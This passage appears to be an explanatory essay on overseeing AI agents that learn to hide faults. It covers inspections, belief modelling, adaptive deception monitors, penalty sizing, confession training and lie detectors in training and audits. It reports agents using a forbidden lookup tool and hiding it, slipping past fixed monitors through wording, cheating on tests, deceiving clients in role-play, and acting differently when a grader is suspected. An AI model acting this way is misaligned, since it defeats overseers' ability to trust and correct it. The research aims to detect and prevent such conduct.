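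The simplest source of extra information is an inspection. Suppose an inspector looks behind the panel at one machine in 50, chosen at random, and the robot loses P points for each cover-up the inspector finds. Each cover-up then loses the robot P/50 points on average, so P has to exceed 100 to make covering unprofitable. The robot loses no points for a repair, however suspicious the inspector is.

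This works even if the robot is sometimes wrong about its own repairs. Friedl and colleagues imagine rewarding their football referee for every call that an infallible video review later confirms. The referee's best policy is to call what they believe happened, even if they sometimes misjudge a play.

### Working out what the person believed

The simulated hand that hovered in front of a ball earned approval because people thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes assigning that approval to grasping, which people believed they saw, rather than to hovering.

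Lang and Forré don't model a belief about every possible sequence of states, as Lang's earlier work did. They assume that people think in terms of a few features, such as "the machine is leaking". A person's values give each feature ω a reward R(ω). The true return of a sequence ξ and the person's rating of an observation o are then

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω)

G_obs(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) × R(ω)

where λ is how strongly a feature is really present and ε is how strongly the person believes it to be present. The two can differ even if the person sees everything. For example, someone can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

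For the leaking machine, take two features, "safe" and "leaking". The person rates a quiet picture at 7 and a visible leak at −20, and a developer knows that they are 90% sure a quiet picture means safety. This gives

0.9 × R(safe) + 0.1 × R(leaking) = 7

R(leaking) = −20

so R(safe) is 10. The developer can now score a covered leak at −20, although the person rated its picture at 7.

The calculation works because there are two unknown values and two different beliefs. If "leaking behind a panel" were a separate feature, the same ratings would fit both a value of 10 for safety and −20 for a hidden leak, and a value of 0 for safety and 70 for a hidden leak. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

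The method also needs λ, so something in the training process must detect that the covered machine is leaking. A simulator can do this but a camera can't, and knowing what people value doesn't reveal which machines leak.

Nobody can write down a person's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement. A developer could use a richer model of beliefs, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the features people care about. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and it would also depend on those representations being accurate about the hidden leak.

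### A few expensive answers and many cheap ones

Inspections cost more than glances at a picture, so a developer has to decide how many of each to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with yes-or-no language tasks. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for an unreliable one produced by a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the unreliable labels first and the correct ones second, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

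| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

On a small budget, many rough labels teach a model more than a few good ones, but on a large budget the rough labels are a waste of money. On a budget in between, rough labels first teach the model roughly what the task is, and the remaining money is then better spent on good labels. At $257, buying good labels only for the cases where the partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy to 79%.

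Larger models also seemed to need fewer correct labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 or 1,024 correctly labeled examples did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. This would help a developer who can carry out only a few hundred inspections.

However, the cheap labels in this experiment came from a small model, whose mistakes are scattered over many kinds of question, while people who see only the picture are wrong about every well-covered leak. Inspecting the cases where the predictor is uncertain would probably not help either, because it should be confident about neat panels. Some inspections therefore have to be random or triggered by something other than the predictor's uncertainty, such as a panel that wasn't there yesterday. Mallen and Belrose also didn't study how to reach accuracy above 99%, which a rare but serious danger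 might require.

### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

An agent can learn to get past a fixed detector, as Uesato and colleagues' agent did. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore train the detector as well as the agent.

Their agent carries out a task and leaves a full record of what it did. An evaluator sees part of this record, usually the final result, and gives the task reward. The monitor, a second language model, reads the whole record and either makes a specific accusation or reports that nothing is wrong. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed and checks the monitor's claim. An ideal verifier would give the monitor

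- +c for correctly exposing a deception
- 0 for correctly reporting that there is none
- −c for anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception

The agent receives its task reward minus λ times this score. In practice, a negative score doesn't change the agent's reward, so the agent gains nothing from a false accusation.

Li and colleagues look for a pair of strategies in which the monitor gives its best response to every possible record, even those the agent never produces, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. They prove that such a pair always exists in a finite game. They call the pair *faithful* if the monitor reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive. Training approximates such a pair by updating the monitor several times for each update of the agent. Their proof that training converges needs strong assumptions, and they call convergence in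 practice an open problem.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

Write Δ(π) for J_obs(π) − J(π), the amount by which evaluators overrate a policy π. Theorem 1 in Li and colleagues' paper assumes a perfect verifier and a truly best policy π* that involves no deception. Every solution of the game is then faithful if, for each deceptive policy π,

λ × (average verifier score for exposing π) > Δ(π) − Δ(π*)

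In the leak example, evaluators overrate covering by 27 points and underrate repairing by 3, so the condition requires an average penalty above 27 − (−3) = 30. But evaluators score covering at 6 and repairing at 4, so any penalty above 2 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof leaves out the difference in true return, which is 28 points here. If a leak were worth −2,000 instead of −20, the theorem would require more than 2,010 points, and anything above 2 would still be enough. The exact requirement is that the penalty exceed J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*), which a developer can estimate without knowing how bad the hidden danger is.

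For task rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues write that any λ above 1 cancels the gain from deception. That holds only if the monitor exposes the deception every time and the verifier gives each accusation full marks. Their verifier gives 0.5 to an accusation that is substantially right but imprecise. If a deception raises the reward from 0 to 1 and the accusation against it scores 0.5, the deception stays profitable until λ exceeds 2.

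*HACKTRACE* (2026) gives an example of a penalty that was too small. A model wrote programs for problems that included some whose visible tests no honest solution could pass. Training subtracted 0.5 times a probe's score for cheating, which averaged 0.88 for cheating solutions that passed the tests and 0.16 for failed attempts:

cheating: 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56

failing: 0 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08

Cheating was still the best available action even though the probe worked well. In separate runs with a weight of 10, the cheating share was only 0.3%. With a second probe at the same weight, the share was 1.2%, but honest attempts lost 2 points to false alarms. So a large penalty is safe only with a detector that rarely flags honest work, which is a reason not to use a penalty of 30 when 3 is enough.

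### How many mistakes can the verifier make?

Theorem 2 in Li and colleagues' paper allows for an imperfect verifier. Let ε be the largest amount by which its average score for any claim about any record differs from the correct score. The monitor still does best by telling the truth if

ε < c/2

With a perfect verifier, a correct report scores at least c higher than an incorrect one. If the verifier's errors change each score by at most ε, a gap of at least c − 2ε remains. For example, take c = 1 and a record with no deception, where "nothing wrong" should score 0 and a false accusation −1. Errors of 0.4 could change these scores to −0.4 and −0.6, so the correct report would still score higher. Errors of 0.6 could change them to −0.6 and −0.4, and training would then teach the monitor to make false accusations. The agent's penalty also has to be large enough to allow for these errors.

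For a verifier that either accepts a claim (+1) or rejects it (−1), an error rate of p changes the average score by 2p. The bound therefore requires an error rate below 25% on *every* claim about every record. Li and colleagues estimated ε by doubling the larger of the verifier's two average error rates. Their main verifier wrongly rejected 8.8% of claims, which gives 0.176, well within the bound. But a verifier that always rejects accusations about one kind of deception could have the same average, if that kind accounts for 8.8% of the cases. Its worst-case error would be 2, so the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

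Restricting what the monitor can report kept errors low. It has to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence against it, and explain in one sentence how the two conflict. Software first checks that both quotations appear word for word in the record, and the verifier then judges whether they support the accusation. Without the quotation check, the verifier approved 51% of false claims, and the trained agent used a forbidden tool almost every time. The agent also did so when the verifier had to score claims without reasoning first, because the verifier then rejected 87% of valid claims.

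### The forbidden lookup

In the main experiment, SearchQA, an agent answered factual questions by searching the web and had to name its sources. It also had a tool called Insider Lookup, which returned the correct answer. The tool's documentation stated that agents doing this work were not authorised to use it. The task reward depended only on whether the answer was right. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. "Compliant success" means a correct answer without the tool.

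| Training | Used the forbidden tool | Used it and hid this | Compliant success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| Task reward only | 99.9% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor giving a verdict | 99.7% | 24.0% | 0.1% |
| Fixed monitor writing accusations | 97.3% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive monitor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.8% |

The fixed monitors barely reduced the agent's use of the tool, but the agent hid that use far more often, by attributing its answer to ordinary search results. Li and colleagues report that under a fixed monitor, the agent used the tool less at first, then more again once it found wording that escaped the penalty. The adaptive monitor closed such loopholes as they appeared. It also worked when it was weaker than the agent. With a 3-billion-parameter monitor, the larger Qwen3-8B stopped using the tool and reached 47.8% compliant success.

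The adaptive monitor's advantage over fixed monitors was smaller for Qwen3-8B. The model's rate of forbidden tool use was 37.0% with one fixed monitor and 24.8% with the other, and neither made it hide the tool more often than ordinary training did. In a shopping task, Qwen3-8B reached 80.5% compliant success with the better fixed monitor and 85.9% with the adaptive one.

Li and colleagues supplied the shortcut and described it in the agent's instructions. In SearchQA and the shopping task, they also began the monitored training with an agent that already relied on forbidden tools. This makes the monitor's job harder because it has to reverse a habit, but also easier because it receives thousands of blatant examples from the start. It would receive far fewer from an agent that came across a subtle trick halfway through training.

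The record also listed each use of the tool in plain words. A monitor could similarly catch a robot that covers a leak with a panel if the record included the visible leak and the robot fetching the panel. If the leak began behind a panel that was already there, the record would contain nothing for the monitor to quote. The monitor works partly because it has access to more information than the evaluator, so it needs complete records that the agent can't alter.

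In a third experiment, the agent played a professional whose private work log described some wrongdoing, such as leaving a backdoor in a client's code, and the client then asked what had gone wrong. In the paper's table, ordinary training cut deception in this role-play from 69.0% to 30.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 80.9% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B. Deception rose only for Gemma-3-4B, from 88.3% to 93.4%, although Li and colleagues write that ordinary training drove it to nearly 100% in all tasks. The reward model received the whole record, including the work log, so its mistakes were probably predictor errors. The adaptive monitor reduced deception to between 6% and 9% for all three models.

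### Rewarding models for admitting faults

An overseer could also ask the agent what it did. Whether an agent admits what it did wrong after ordinary training seems to be partly luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to report when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed. They then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds, rewarding only correct solutions. By the end, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. By the researchers' measure, the admission rate varied 3.9 times as much as the solve rate.

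On average, admissions fell only from 68% to 63%, and in half of the runs they became more common. So the reward did not consistently teach the model to conceal failures. It left the rate of admissions largely undetermined, and tiny differences between runs had large effects. With the seed fixed, changes in hardware rounding moved the rate between 19% and 85%. Use of the phrase "Thanks for the question" drifted just as widely when nothing in training determined it. When training included an explicit rule for the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed it perfectly to the end.

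Reinforcement learning also tends to penalize the whole of a failed answer, including the sentence that admits the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues exempted that sentence from the penalty, and admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. Larger follow-ups didn't show that this exemption makes runs more consistent. Penalizing drift from the starting model, only on failed answers in the proper format, did make runs more consistent, but it somewhat lowered the small model's success rate.

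Another option is to reward admissions directly. Li and colleagues cite *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) as an example of giving confessions a separate reward, but object that this depends on a model recognising its own faults. The leak example shows a second limit. Suppose the robot earns 1 extra point for an accurate report, and the report never affects its other score.

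| What the robot does | Denies any leak | Reports truthfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the leak | 5 | 5 |
| Covers the leak | 6 | 7 |

The robot now scores highest by covering the leak and saying so. This is an improvement because its owner can send somebody to fix the machine, but the robot still earns more points by hiding the leak from the camera. If the owner deducts points for what the robot confesses, the robot again has a reason to deny it. Somebody also has to check a sample of the reports, since rewarding reports for sounding candid would favour harmless confessions.

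Training a model on examples of confession can make it more likely to admit a hidden objective, without rewarding it for doing so. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then confess them. The models were then more likely to reveal a hidden harmful objective when questioned about tasks in which they had one. *Spilling the Beans* reports an F1 score of 0.98 for detecting such objectives by questioning, against 0 for the untrained model. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of accusations that were right.) This training can't reveal a danger that the model has no information about, but it could help auditors who can only exchange messages with a model, like the team that failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment.

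### Should developers train on the alarm or keep it for audits?

A developer with a good detector can put it into training, where it changes what the agent learns, or keep it out and use it to examine the finished agent. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the first option. Their data paired truthful and deceptive answers to about 65,000 questions. Simulated reviewers valued the truth at 1, a lie that the detector missed at 2 and a lie that it caught at −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie is worth

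2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than 1 whenever t is above one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be enough, if the agent's lies are like the ones in the data.

Under reinforcement learning, in which the model tried out its own answers, it lied more than 85% of the time once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. It had learned to tell the lies the detector missed. The detector read the internal activity of the original model, not the one in training, so the model in training evaded it through wording alone. With a catch rate of 95%, only 8% of answers were lies.

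Two other training choices limited lying. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model brought lying close to zero, even at a catch rate of about 70%. Training on fixed pairs of answers, without letting the model try out new ones, kept lying below 25% at realistic catch rates, probably because the model had little chance to discover what the detector missed.

The strongest argument for training on an alarm is that it produces honest models under the right conditions, which may not be hard to meet. Cundy and Gleave raised the detector's catch rate from about 68% to 91% by accepting one false alarm in 100 truthful answers instead of one in 1,000. Leaving the detector out of training does not change the reward for lying. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether their result extends to much more capable models, which may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

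The argument for using a detector only in audits is that training against it can make its results less useful as evidence. In the accidental run at Google, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but took more of them without saying so. In Li and colleagues' role-play, Qwen3-8B ended up deceiving 80.1% of the time with one fixed monitor and 96.6% with the other, compared with 30.9% with no monitor. If a detector has never influenced training, the agent hasn't been trained to evade it, so the detector's error rate on new cases is more likely to be close to the one its developers measured.

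Developers who discard each agent that fails an audit and train again will get a safe agent only if training sometimes produces safe agents. Suppose the reward still favours hiding, so that every training run produces an agent that covers leaks, and an audit catches 80% of these agents. The developers will pass an agent after five attempts on average, and that agent will still cover leaks.

The agent may also behave differently when it suspects an audit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. The early version's beliefs about its grader had little effect on its honesty. The late version broke an explicit promise in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the opposite. If such a model recognises an honesty test, the result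 does not reliably predict how it behaves elsewhere.

Monitoring can be used for both training and audits, as long as each relies on different signals. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. For the maintenance robot, random inspections are the better training signal, because the robot can improve its results only by leaving fewer leaks, provided it can't predict or deceive the inspector. A probe on the robot's planning model is better kept for audits, since a policy trained against the probe might learn to plan cover-ups that the probe misses. An alarm predictor trained on people's reactions to pictures can reasonably penalise visible leaks during training, but in both training and audits, a prediction that a neat panel won't alarm anyone is little evidence that there is no leak.
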